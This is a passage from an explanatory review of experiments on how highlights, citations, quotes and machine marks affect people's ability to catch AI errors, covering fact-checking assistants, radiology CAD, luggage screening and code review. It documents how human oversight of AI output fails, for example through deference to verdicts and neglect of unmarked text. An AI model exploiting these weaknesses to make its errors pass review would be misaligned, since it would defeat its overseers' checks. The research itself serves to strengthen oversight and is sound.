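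Suppose 7 percent of responses from students without highlights timed out, equally often on right and wrong answers, and no student with highlights ran out of time. Without these time-outs, students without highlights would have rejected about 15.5 percent of right answers, the same as students with highlights, and caught about 70 percent of wrong ones. Highlights would then have no benefit on right answers, but most of their harm on wrong answers would remain. That harm would also look more like poorer judgment (a d′ of 1.1 with highlights and 1.5 without) and less like leniency.

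Catch rates also varied more among students with highlights, with a standard deviation of 30 points compared with 22 without. Each student judged only about five wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 20 points, but 30 suggests that highlights misled some students much more than others. If the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point fall in the catch rate is about 2.6 times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. The rise of less than six points on right answers is smaller than its standard error, so the true gain could easily be zero. If it is zero, the break-even point is 100 percent, and highlights would improve only speed, never accuracy.

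### Highlighted words in reviews

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern, but not on every task. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were mainly positive. Each worker judged 50 reviews with the help of an AI that was right on 84 percent of them, about as often as people working alone. One group saw the AI's verdict and its confidence score. Another also saw highlights on the words that contributed most to the verdict. Each group had about 100 people.

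Overall accuracy on the beer reviews was 89 percent without highlights and 88 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers with highlights did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the two changes nearly cancelled out, as in the engineer's invented figures.

On book reviews, though, workers with highlights did about 5 percent better than the other group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot. Workers learned after each review whether they had answered correctly, so a few obvious mistakes could have taught them to distrust the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30 percent of the people who judged books said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 percent for beers. One had stopped taking its advice after getting two answers wrong. The researchers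 proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it's plausible. It would mean that highlights are less persuasive to people who have seen the AI fail, though few offices tell reviewers right away which errors they missed.

Other researchers often cite this work for its conclusion that explanations make people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it is correct. Part of the support comes from a third task, law school admission test questions, in which the explanations were written arguments. Highlights were tested only on the two sets of reviews, and the results for cases where the AI was wrong conflicted between them.

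Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the words that supported each possible verdict. One book review opened with praise and ended with a complaint, and the AI wrongly judged it positive. A worker who saw only the praise highlighted might stop reading there, but highlighting the complaint in a second colour would give them a reason to continue. In a pilot with beer reviews, two-sided highlights did less harm than one-sided ones when the AI was wrong. In the main experiment, one version showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. This made workers less likely to agree with those unsure verdicts but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

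### Citations that support nothing

If people accept an answer because it has a citation, the content of the cited page should hardly matter. Ding and colleagues tested this with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Of those who saw citations, some got links to relevant web pages, and the rest got links to pages the software had found for other people's questions.

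Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.12, about a third as much.

The lower trust in random citations was probably due partly to chance, rather than entirely to people noticing that the links were irrelevant. A citation appeared only as a number in brackets, and people had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for fewer than one in ten answers with citations. Those answers would have had to lose nearly three points each to lower the average by 0.27, but the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Ding and colleagues also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if they were independent, although each person gave ten, which makes their results look more certain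 than they are.

In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed 4,927 American adults AI-written search results on topics such as vaccines, immigration and inflation. People trusted the results more, and were more willing to share them, when they came with reference links. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. Li and Aral call this a "veneer of rigor". The effect was stronger among people without a college degree, and it was statistically significant on only three of the nine topics.

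Both experiments measured trust in answers that were not necessarily wrong. A person can trust an answer a little more and still reject it when it's false, so neither result shows how often people would catch wrong answers. Li and Aral also found that people shown links clicked more and spent longer on the results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that links simply make people stop checking.

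Votes from everyday use are consistent with the trust ratings. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems and chose the better one. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in a statistical model of the votes, where zero would mean no association). These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. The voters were also choosing the answer they preferred rather than looking for errors.

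### When people examine the evidence

The main counterargument is that sources sometimes make people more critical. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read three retrieved passages seem to have caught at least as many errors as people with the full article.

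Fok and Weld's point about verification may explain the difference. The retrieved passages could contradict a wrong answer, whereas the colours in the fog bank problem could only confirm the parts the model had got right. If this is the reason, pointers mislead people most when they confirm the correct parts of a wrong answer.

The effect of citations also depends on who is reading. *SciArena* (2025) describes a voting platform like Search Arena, but with scientific questions and researchers as judges. The researchers clearly preferred answers whose citations were relevant and supported the claims beside them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that researchers liked a variety of sources but preferred fewer citations overall. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered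 an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, judges with doctoral-level training also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. All these judges could open the sources, and they would have been less easily persuaded by a citation number alone.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people, though. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) saw signs of excessive trust when five graduate students checked a chatbot's answers against tables of retrieved facts, but five people are too few to show how common this is. Stronger evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA, an AI that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Before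 giving a final answer, the doctors rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

When doctors began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to. When doctors began with a wrong answer and CORA gave the correct one, they adopted it 76.9 percent of the time if a citation seemed to support it and 34 percent if none did.

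Every case included citations and the doctors had to assess each one, so they were not reacting merely to a citation being there. It was reasonable for them to be swayed, because on the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. The problem was the minority of wrong answers that had plausible support.

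The comparison can't show that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, and the wrong answers with apparent support may have been harder to recognise as wrong even without the citations. Testing this would require showing doctors the same wrong answer with different citations.

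## The case that pointers draw attention away from what is unmarked

The engineer in the bridge example could read page 61 carefully and sceptically, give the yellow highlighting no weight, and still approve a wrong answer, because the condition that overturns it is on page 74.

A reviewer who searches a report for one passage sees much of the other material along the way. With a pointer, the reviewer skips both the search and that other material. If this is a real danger, pointers should do the most harm when the evidence of an error lies outside the marked passage, while errors that the passage exposes should be at least as easy to catch as before. Most of the research evidence comes from people looking for objects in images, because experimenters can measure both what people find and where they look in these tasks.

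### Why a shorter search sees less

In the simplest model of visual search, a person inspects one object at a time and stops on reaching the target, on average about halfway through. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use this model to work out how much time a cue should save. Without a cue,

search time = a + nT/2,

where n is the number of other objects, T is the time needed to inspect one and rule it out, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A cue that is always right leaves one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, a cue cut the time people took to find an object in a room from 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues calculate from this that a was about 4.6 seconds and T about a third of a second.

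Warden (2024) explains in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* that when there is no target, a person has to inspect everything, which takes a + nT. Reviewers are often in this position, because when they check whether anything contradicts a marked passage, usually nothing does. With the figures above and 32 objects, finding one target takes about 10 seconds unaided and 5 with a cue, but making sure that nothing else is there takes about 15 seconds either way, so the cue saves time only if the person skips the remaining objects.

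In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman draw on older research on radiologists to distinguish search errors, in which a person never looks at the target, from recognition errors, in which the person looks at it briefly and moves on without realising what it is. They had students look for a letter T among Ls on a mottled background, sometimes with a yellow square around every letter. With the squares, the students missed fewer of the faintest Ts. Eye tracking showed that they looked closer to the letters and spent less time on each glance, and that most of the remaining misses of faint Ts seemed to be recognition errors. The squares apparently led the students to look at places they would otherwise have skipped, without helping them process what they saw there.

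Every letter had one of those squares, so they couldn't mislead anyone. A box around a single object presumably attracts the eyes too, but draws them away from everything outside it.

### Circles and borders on luggage scans

A direct cue, such as the red frame on an airport X-ray, marks a target's location, while an indirect cue signals only that a target is present. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared the two in a simulated luggage check. The direct cue was a green circle around a suspicious object, and the indirect cue was a green border around the whole image.

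With a border around an image, people must still search the whole image, so the border should not narrow their attention or save them much time. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, point out that under the serial model such a cue mainly lets people stop sooner when it signals that a bag is safe. They had 45 novices uncover grey X-ray images through a movable window that showed about 6 percent of the image at a time. An indirect cue that was right 85 percent of the time made the novices' performance worse overall. Most of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and the novices found those faster and more accurately while uncovering less of the image. People's expectations about where to look can evidently narrow their search even when nothing on the screen marks the place.

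Goh's participants completed one session with a cue and a second without, while a control group had no cue in either. People used the circle better than the border, and making the cue more reliable improved performance with the circle but made little difference with the border. In the second session, people who had started with a cue did better than the control group, and those who had used the more reliable circle did best. Eye tracking showed that people with circles had spent longer looking at the targets than people with borders, which could have taught them what to look for. Practice with marks can therefore make people better at finding unmarked targets of the same kind, at least over a few hours.

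But the circle has to be in the right place. In another luggage experiment published the same year, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students look for knives in greyscale images. These students also did better with direct cues, especially reliable ones. When the cue marked the wrong object, however, they missed most of the knives, according to a summary by Huegli and colleagues, who call such a mark a miscue if the image contains a real target elsewhere. A false mark on an image with no target can waste time or cause a false alarm, but there is no target for it to distract people from.

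In a larger comparison, *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people to look for prohibited items in X-ray images of cabin luggage. Twenty had no help. The others used a system of either low or high reliability that gave them direct cues, indirect cues, or a free choice of either kind or none. Direct cues gave a clear advantage in both detection and speed. Letting people choose brought no benefit, partly because they settled on a favourite setting instead of adapting it to the task.

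Cues can have an overall advantage like this and still greatly reduce accuracy when they are wrong. Warden and colleagues measured both effects in an experiment with augmented-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the real world. Participants studied a picture of an object made of toy blocks for five seconds, then had to find it among 48 such objects around a room. Without cues, they chose correctly about 65 percent of the time. For half of the 56 participants, the cues were wrong on two of every twelve trials. When the cue was an arrow pointing to an object, this group chose correctly on 89 percent of trials if the arrow was right and 13 percent if it was wrong. When the cue was a picture of the target that stayed on the display but didn't show its location, the figures were 80 and 43 percent.

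Weighting these by how often each cue was right gives an accuracy of about 76 percent with the arrow and 74 percent with the picture, and people were also much faster with the arrow. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, their answers would be more accurate with the arrow than with the picture only if the arrow was right more than about 77 percent of the time, and more accurate than with no help only if it was right more than about 68 percent of the time.

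The wrong arrows in this experiment were false marks that pointed to a lookalike when the real target was not in the room, so the correct response was to report the target absent. The errors therefore show that people didn't examine the marked object closely enough, not that they overlooked something elsewhere. As evidence of such oversights, Warden and colleagues cite earlier military experiments in which headset cues made people less likely to notice other important threats that had no cue. Warden (2024) tested this in three further experiments, on a desktop display, with a headset and in virtual reality. Participants looked for a routine target that sometimes had a cue and a less expected but more important target that never had one. Cues made the searches more efficient overall, and there was only a trend towards missing the important target.

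### A bomb detector and a missed knife

The students in these experiments had little practice, and professionals might search more thoroughly regardless of what a machine marks. Huegli and colleagues tested this with 112 airport screeners and analysed the results of 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed the task. The main test had 534 colour X-ray images of cabin bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. Screeners had 15 seconds for each bag, and before rejecting one they had to click on the object they thought was dangerous.

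A simulated explosives detector framed 48 of the 64 bombs (a 75 percent hit rate) and wrongly framed harmless items 32 times (a 7 percent false alarm rate). Screeners were randomly assigned to three groups, which differed only in which bags had the wrong frames.

| Group | Wrong frames in bags without a weapon | Wrong frames in bags with a gun | Wrong frames in bags with a knife | Bombs found | Response time for bombs |
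|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False marks only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 3.3 s |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% | 3.4 s |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% | 3.3 s |

The small differences in bombs found and response times were not statistically significant, but screeners in the miscues group (p = 0.04) and the mixed group (p = 0.02) found fewer knives than those in the group where no knife bag had a frame. Huegli and colleagues put the difference at about 8 percent. Miscues reduced detection less for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, although the mixed group found significantly fewer guns than the group with only false marks.

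Eight percent probably understates the harm, because it is an average over all 32 knives. Only 16 of the knife bags in the miscues group had a frame on something else, and only eight in the mixed group. If both groups lost about eight percentage points and the frames did no harm in the other bags, the loss in the misframed bags was about 16 points in the miscues group and 32 in the mixed group. (The miscues may also have changed how screeners searched bags without a frame, in which case these estimates are too high.)

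The mixed group did no better than the miscues group even though it had half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues think this is because a wrong frame in the miscues group always meant that a gun or knife was elsewhere in the bag. Screeners who noticed this could treat a wrong frame as a warning to keep looking. In the mixed group, as at a real airport, a wrong frame usually gave no such clue.

Screeners recognised many of the miscues as wrong, so believing the miscues can't be the whole explanation. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue makes people stop searching for other items. But response times for guns and knives didn't differ between the groups, which is hard to reconcile with people giving up sooner. Perhaps they spent time deciding about the frame that they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the bag. For document reviewers, this would mean that rejecting a bad citation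 is not enough if they then feel they have done the check.

The effect was also limited in this experiment, because the trained screeners still found most of the 16 bombs that the detector left unmarked. Even if they found every bomb that had a frame, they must have found at least 60 percent of the unmarked ones to reach their overall hit rates. The experiment doesn't show how many of the unmarked bombs they would have found without a detector, because every group had one.

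In this experiment, the detector was built to find explosives, and the screeners missed knives. Similarly, a highlight marking the answer to a question about bearings could distract an engineer from a warning about a cracked pier, and a test limited to the bearings question would not detect this. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every framed bag for a further search and still having screeners inspect the whole image.

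### Where radiologists look

Huegli and colleagues did not record eye movements, but they cite a 2012 experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe in which people mainly inspected the marked areas. More recent research has tracked the eye movements of radiologists using commercial AI.

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had 12 breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, both with and without AI that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5 percent of the breast instead of 11.1 percent, and they looked at the region of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Reading time hardly changed, and their gaze reached the cancer no sooner.

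The readers also became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on average it was. But these averages include all the cases where the AI scored the right region, and a narrower gaze does no harm in those cases. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reported that the researchers said steering the eyes could raise concerns about automation bias.

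In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme judged 60 cases without AI and judged the same cases with it six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They also moved their eyes slightly less with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

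Looking fell by 6 percent, while cancer detection fell by 45 percent. Narrower attention can't explain most of the drop in detection unless the lost glances were precisely the ones that would have landed on the cancers. It seems more likely that many readers looked at the cancer, had doubts, and took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was there. If so, getting readers to look at the unmarked area again would not be enough.

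Marks can also make people look at more of an image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. When the box was correct, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they took 4.9 seconds longer overall and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that marks on colon scans also drew radiologists to polyps sooner but lengthened the reading.

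Practice may explain part of the extra looking in the chest X-ray experiment. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, when they already knew the task and could work faster.

The radiologists' individual results are more informative than the average. Twelve of the X-rays had a nodule but no box, even in the session with boxes. Two of the radiologists found slightly more of these nodules in that session than in the session without boxes. The third found eight of the twelve in the session without boxes and only two in the session with them. This radiologist was also by far the quickest, typically spending about five seconds on an image with a correct box and covering 53 percent of the lungs, compared with at least 13 seconds and 74 percent for the other two. Twelve images and three people can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits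 the search model, in which readers who go on to search everything gain little speed from the boxes and keep finding unmarked nodules.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass on a mammogram when it lay outside the mark. Warnings might persuade more people to search the whole image. In the later study *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning about the marks changed little. An explicit instruction not to use them reduced misses when the mark was wrong, though not when cancers were rarer. Even with that instruction, people missed more cancers with a wrong mark than with a correct one.

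### Reviewers of computer code

Code review is closer to checking a document, since the reviewer reads line by line and evidence of a problem may be anywhere in the text. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers and analysed 72 of their reviews. The programs were short, from 75 to 528 lines, and contained 48 planted problems in all, such as duplicated code, misleading comments and logical errors.

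The developers reviewed code under three conditions. In the first, they started from scratch. In the second, they started with a ChatGPT review and could keep, change or delete its comments, which were attached to particular lines. The third imitated an ideal future tool. Tufano and colleagues wrote comments that identified every planted problem, had ChatGPT rephrase them and told the developers that software had produced them.

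| | From scratch | ChatGPT's review | Ideal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

ChatGPT's reviews had already covered 42 percent of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added very few others. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the comments biased the developers towards the marked lines. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), by other researchers, goes further and describes the automated review as counterproductive because it made people focus only on the marked locations and overlook problems elsewhere.

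If the developers had kept all of ChatGPT's correct finds and then searched for the remaining problems as well as people working from scratch, they would have found 42 + 0.5 × 58 = 71 percent of the problems, 21 points more than they did. The shortfall looks like neglect of the unmarked code, but the figures don't quite prove it, because the calculation assumes that the problems ChatGPT missed were no harder to find than the others. If ChatGPT mostly found what people would have found anyway, the total would have stayed near 50 percent without any neglect.

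The ideal review allows a better comparison, because it marked exactly the planted problems and nothing else. Developers who had it reported 9.6 problems on average. Four of those came from the review, so they found 5.6 themselves. Developers working from scratch reported 7.7, of which roughly two were planted, so they found about 5.7 others. On this rough count, the marks didn't reduce the number of other problems developers found.

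Developers commented on a similar number of lines in all three conditions, but those who started with existing comments tended to choose the same lines as one another. Two people who start from the same marks are more likely to miss the same problems, even if neither searches less than usual. This matters for any organisation that relies on a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed.

The comments did not save time either. The apparent slowdown in the table was not statistically significant, and with 24 reviews in each condition the experiment could easily have missed real differences. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing automated comments only after a reviewer has finished an independent search. This would not make reviews faster, but it would keep the comments from influencing that search.

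Marks can also broaden what a reviewer looks for. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and others in which 85 participants reviewed code, and existing comments helped them find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Reviewers can also miss problems when nothing is marked. In an experiment by Fregnan and others with 106 people, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they opened first.

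### Highlighted text

There is much less evidence for ordinary documents. The clearest hint comes from the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which a student may have overlooked the field goal that was not highlighted, but that is a single case. One participant in the risk-of-bias experiment by Soboczenski and colleagues raised the risk that reviewers would read only the suggested text, but the researchers did not measure how often this happened. Irons and colleagues showed some people only three passages from the article, so those people had no unmarked text to neglect.

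*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study code review with a different kind of mark. Labels attributed some segments to a language model but did not point to possible errors. Reviewers kept much the same overall process but adjusted what they looked for. Those with more trust in AI expected fewer logical errors in the labelled segments, and a test manager with six years' experience gave such code little attention unless there was time to spare. A mark can evidently also turn people away from the marked part, depending on what they think it means.

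How far the findings on images apply to text probably depends on the text's length. The moderators in Calabrese and colleagues' study coped with faulty marks on posts short enough to see all at once. Radiologists and bag screeners can also at least glimpse the unmarked parts of an X-ray. But an engineer whose file opens at page 61 won't see page 74 at all without going to it.

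## Whether the pointer comes with the AI's verdict

The engineer in the bridge example sees the AI's "yes" and the highlighted sentence at the same moment, so either could be the reason the engineer misses a wrong answer. Separating their effects requires four groups of people: one with no help, one with only the pointer, one with only the verdict and one with both. If pointers make people credulous, the catch rate should be lower in the pointer-only group than in the group with no help. If the verdict is the cause, the catch rate should be lower only in the two groups that see the verdict.

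Jain and colleagues came closest to this design with their fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind. A chatbot wrote the sentences that raters judged, and the assistant, a second AI, gave its own verdict on each one. The experimenters always showed raters the sentence and varied only which parts of the assistant's work they showed. In the engineer's case, the pointer-only condition would keep the chatbot's "yes" on the screen, and a second tool would open page 61 without giving a verdict on that "yes".

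### An assistant with removable parts

The assistant is a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task on demonstrations by skilled human fact-checkers. After collecting quotes, it writes a short argument about each claim in the sentence, citing the quotes. It then rates each claim and the whole sentence, which passes only if every claim passes.

In an example from Jain and colleagues, an assistant checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It quotes one source that puts adults' daily need at 40 mg and another that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. It argues that strawberries are therefore a good source and rates the sentence accurate, with 95 percent confidence. It also quotes a third source, which puts the usual content anywhere from 5 to 50 mg, but its argument doesn't mention that range. A person who sees only the quotes has to weigh all three.

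The 1,918 test sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer. Jain and colleagues had 475 people from the recruitment site Prolific rate the sentences without help. Their majority vote was right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the assistant.

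People did better where the assistant was unsure. On 280 sentences, no more than 62 percent of the assistant's repeated runs agreed on a verdict. Its verdict was right on 60.5 percent of them, and the human majority was right on about 71 percent. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the assistant brought accuracy on the full set to 89.3 percent. (Jain and colleagues picked the 62 percent threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, which flatters the combined figures a little.)

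The main experiment used ten separate groups to compare ways of helping people with the 280 hard cases. One group worked without the assistant's output, eight each saw a different selection from it, and one saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. All ten groups could search the web.

### Quotes alone and quotes with a conclusion

Raters who saw the search results and the quotes, with no argument or verdict, were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for unassisted raters (p = 0.023). No other kind of help raised accuracy significantly.

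The table splits the results by whether the assistant's verdict was right. A rater counts as catching a wrong verdict if they rate the sentence correctly, even if they never saw the verdict.

| | No help | Search results and quotes | Quotes, argument and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 67.3% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 71.3% | 79.3% | 86% |
| Catch rate H | 61.5% | 64.0% | about 45% (derived) |
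| Sensitivity d′ (derived) | about 0.9 | about 1.2 | about 1.0 |
| Criterion c (derived; lower is stricter) | about 0.13 | about 0.23 | about 0.60 |

With the quotes alone, raters got better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones and stayed about as strict. Raters who also saw the argument and verdict agreed with the assistant far more often than raters with no help, but were scarcely better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

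The cases people check affect which display looks better. At the error rates in the table, people are more accurate with the fuller display than with the quotes whenever the assistant is right more than about 74 percent of the time. On a random sample of Gemini's sentences, the assistant was right 87.7 percent of the time. A company that tested both displays on such a sample could easily choose the fuller one, because people would be right about 81 percent of the time with it and 77 percent with the quotes. Either way, they would be less accurate than the assistant alone. Human checks are worth having only on the hard cases, where people are more accurate with the quotes.

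The overall advantage of the quotes is not firmly established. Its p-value of 0.023 would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing nine kinds of help against one baseline. The quotes and the fuller display did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The evidence that the catch rate dropped with the fuller display is much stronger (p < 0.001).

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the pointer itself. One group saw the search results without the selected quotes and scored 68.7 percent, barely above the unassisted group. That suggests the gain came from selecting the quotes, but the gap between 68.7 and 73.3 percent was not significant.

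### The verdict and the argument behind it

Jain and colleagues found significant overreliance in three groups. Two saw the verdict with the quotes and the argument, and the third saw it with only a confidence score. The researchers conclude that people defer to a verdict when other information accompanies it.

Judging by the regression coefficients, showing the verdict with a confidence score lowered the catch rate by about nine points, which was just statistically significant. Showing the verdict alone, or the argument without the verdict, lowered it by roughly four to eight points, which was not significant. These losses are too similar to treat one as harmful and the others as safe. Showing the argument and verdict together lowered the catch rate about twice as much as showing either alone, and an argument that "multiple sources confirm" a claim more or less reveals the verdict anyway.

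No group saw the quotes and the verdict without the argument. This is a limitation, because many commercial tools display only an answer and a citation. The experiment shows that quotes alone are safe and that quotes, verdict and argument together are not, but it doesn't show how safe an answer with only a citation is.

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent of their ratings right. Without help, these raters caught 67.1 percent of the assistant's errors, compared with 61.4 percent for raters not offered the bonus. With the argument and verdict on screen, however, raters offered the bonus caught only about 40 percent, estimated from the coefficients. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The results may differ because a person can always tell whether a path leads out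 of a maze, whereas a rater who distrusts a plausible argument about a web page may not know what to look for next.

Every form of help made raters slower than working alone, and search results by themselves slowed them most. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters who were shown quotes opened and read the linked pages. If so, the quotes improved accuracy partly by prompting more checking.

### Good evidence under a wrong verdict

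The 64 percent catch rate with quotes is the most encouraging figure in the table because it suggests that people can use an AI's evidence without repeating its mistakes. But Jain and colleagues caution that they sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, and a wrong verdict can follow from good quotes. For example, the assistant might quote the decisive sentence and then misread it. A rater who sees only the quotes can read that sentence correctly, and the result counts as catching a wrong verdict even though the quotes were sound.

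The choice of cases makes this more likely. For each of the 280 sentences, at least 38 percent of the assistant's runs reached the opposite verdict, so the material it found must often have been compatible with either verdict. An AI that is confidently wrong may instead have found a misleading page and quoted it accurately. Under this scheme, the assistant would have decided such cases by itself, without a human seeing them. To learn whether people resist bad quotes, an experimenter would have to sort the cases by quote quality.

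### Practised raters

To test how accurate people and the assistant could be together, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotes, and took the majority vote. Using these votes for the uncertain sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent for the assistant alone, or about 167 errors in the full set instead of 236. Few experiments have shown people improving on an AI that outperforms them.

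But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, and people were getting better at the task. In a later round, raters without help scored 74.1 percent on the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3 percent. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. The complete display, with argument, verdict and confidence score, now lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent (p = 0.004).

| Who decided the uncertain sentences (later round, majority votes) | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
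|---|---|
| Raters without help | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Raters with the complete display | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement over the assistant's 87.7 percent therefore came from practised people working without a pointer. Quotes seem to have given beginners some of the benefit that others got from practice, perhaps by showing them what a useful source looks like. Staff who check the same kind of document every day should get results closer to those of the later round, where the quotes made little difference and the verdict did harm.

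### Passages against ChatGPT's explanations

An earlier, smaller experiment found the same contrast. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were true, and all had been written by other people from Wikipedia to fool readers.

One group saw only the claims. A second saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked for each claim. A third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from the same paragraphs, which began with a verdict on whether the claim was true. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims.

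Overall, people judged 73 percent of claims correctly with the paragraphs and 74 percent with the explanations, up from 59 percent with neither. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 with the explanations. The explanations therefore look better overall, but the paragraphs look better when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Catch rate H | d′ (derived) | c (derived; lower is stricter) |
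|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | about 0.3 | about 0.15 |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% | about 0.9 | about 0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | about 0.75 | about 0.76 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 0.95 | about 0.65 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 0.75 | about 0.23 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people with only the explanation did worse than people with only the claim. Those with the explanation spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many said afterwards that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Those who caught a mistake often noticed a contradiction in ChatGPT's answer. For example, ChatGPT labeled a claim false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its answer then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial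 place as a cemetery in the Bronx.

The group given both the paragraphs and an explanation is the most relevant here. They saw the same paragraphs as the second group, plus a verdict and an argument that cited the paragraphs. They were about as good as the second group at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but more lenient. They also took slightly longer, 2.7 minutes per claim, so they weren't simply skipping the paragraphs. Most of those who caught a mistake used the paragraphs to do it. Seeing the evidence helped, but on the derived figures it did not fully undo the effect of seeing the verdict.

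With only 16 people per group and four or five wrong verdicts each, these catch rates could be off by ten points or more. Neither difference between the paragraphs with and without the explanation was statistically significant. The pattern is still credible because Jain and colleagues also found it with a stronger AI and different sentences, and Irons and colleagues found much the same contrast between passages and explanations of news articles.

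The verdict can't explain all of the harm, however. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, both groups of students saw the AI's conclusions, and the colours still lowered the catch rate. A pointer that is part of an argument seems to work differently from one that only directs the reader to a source.

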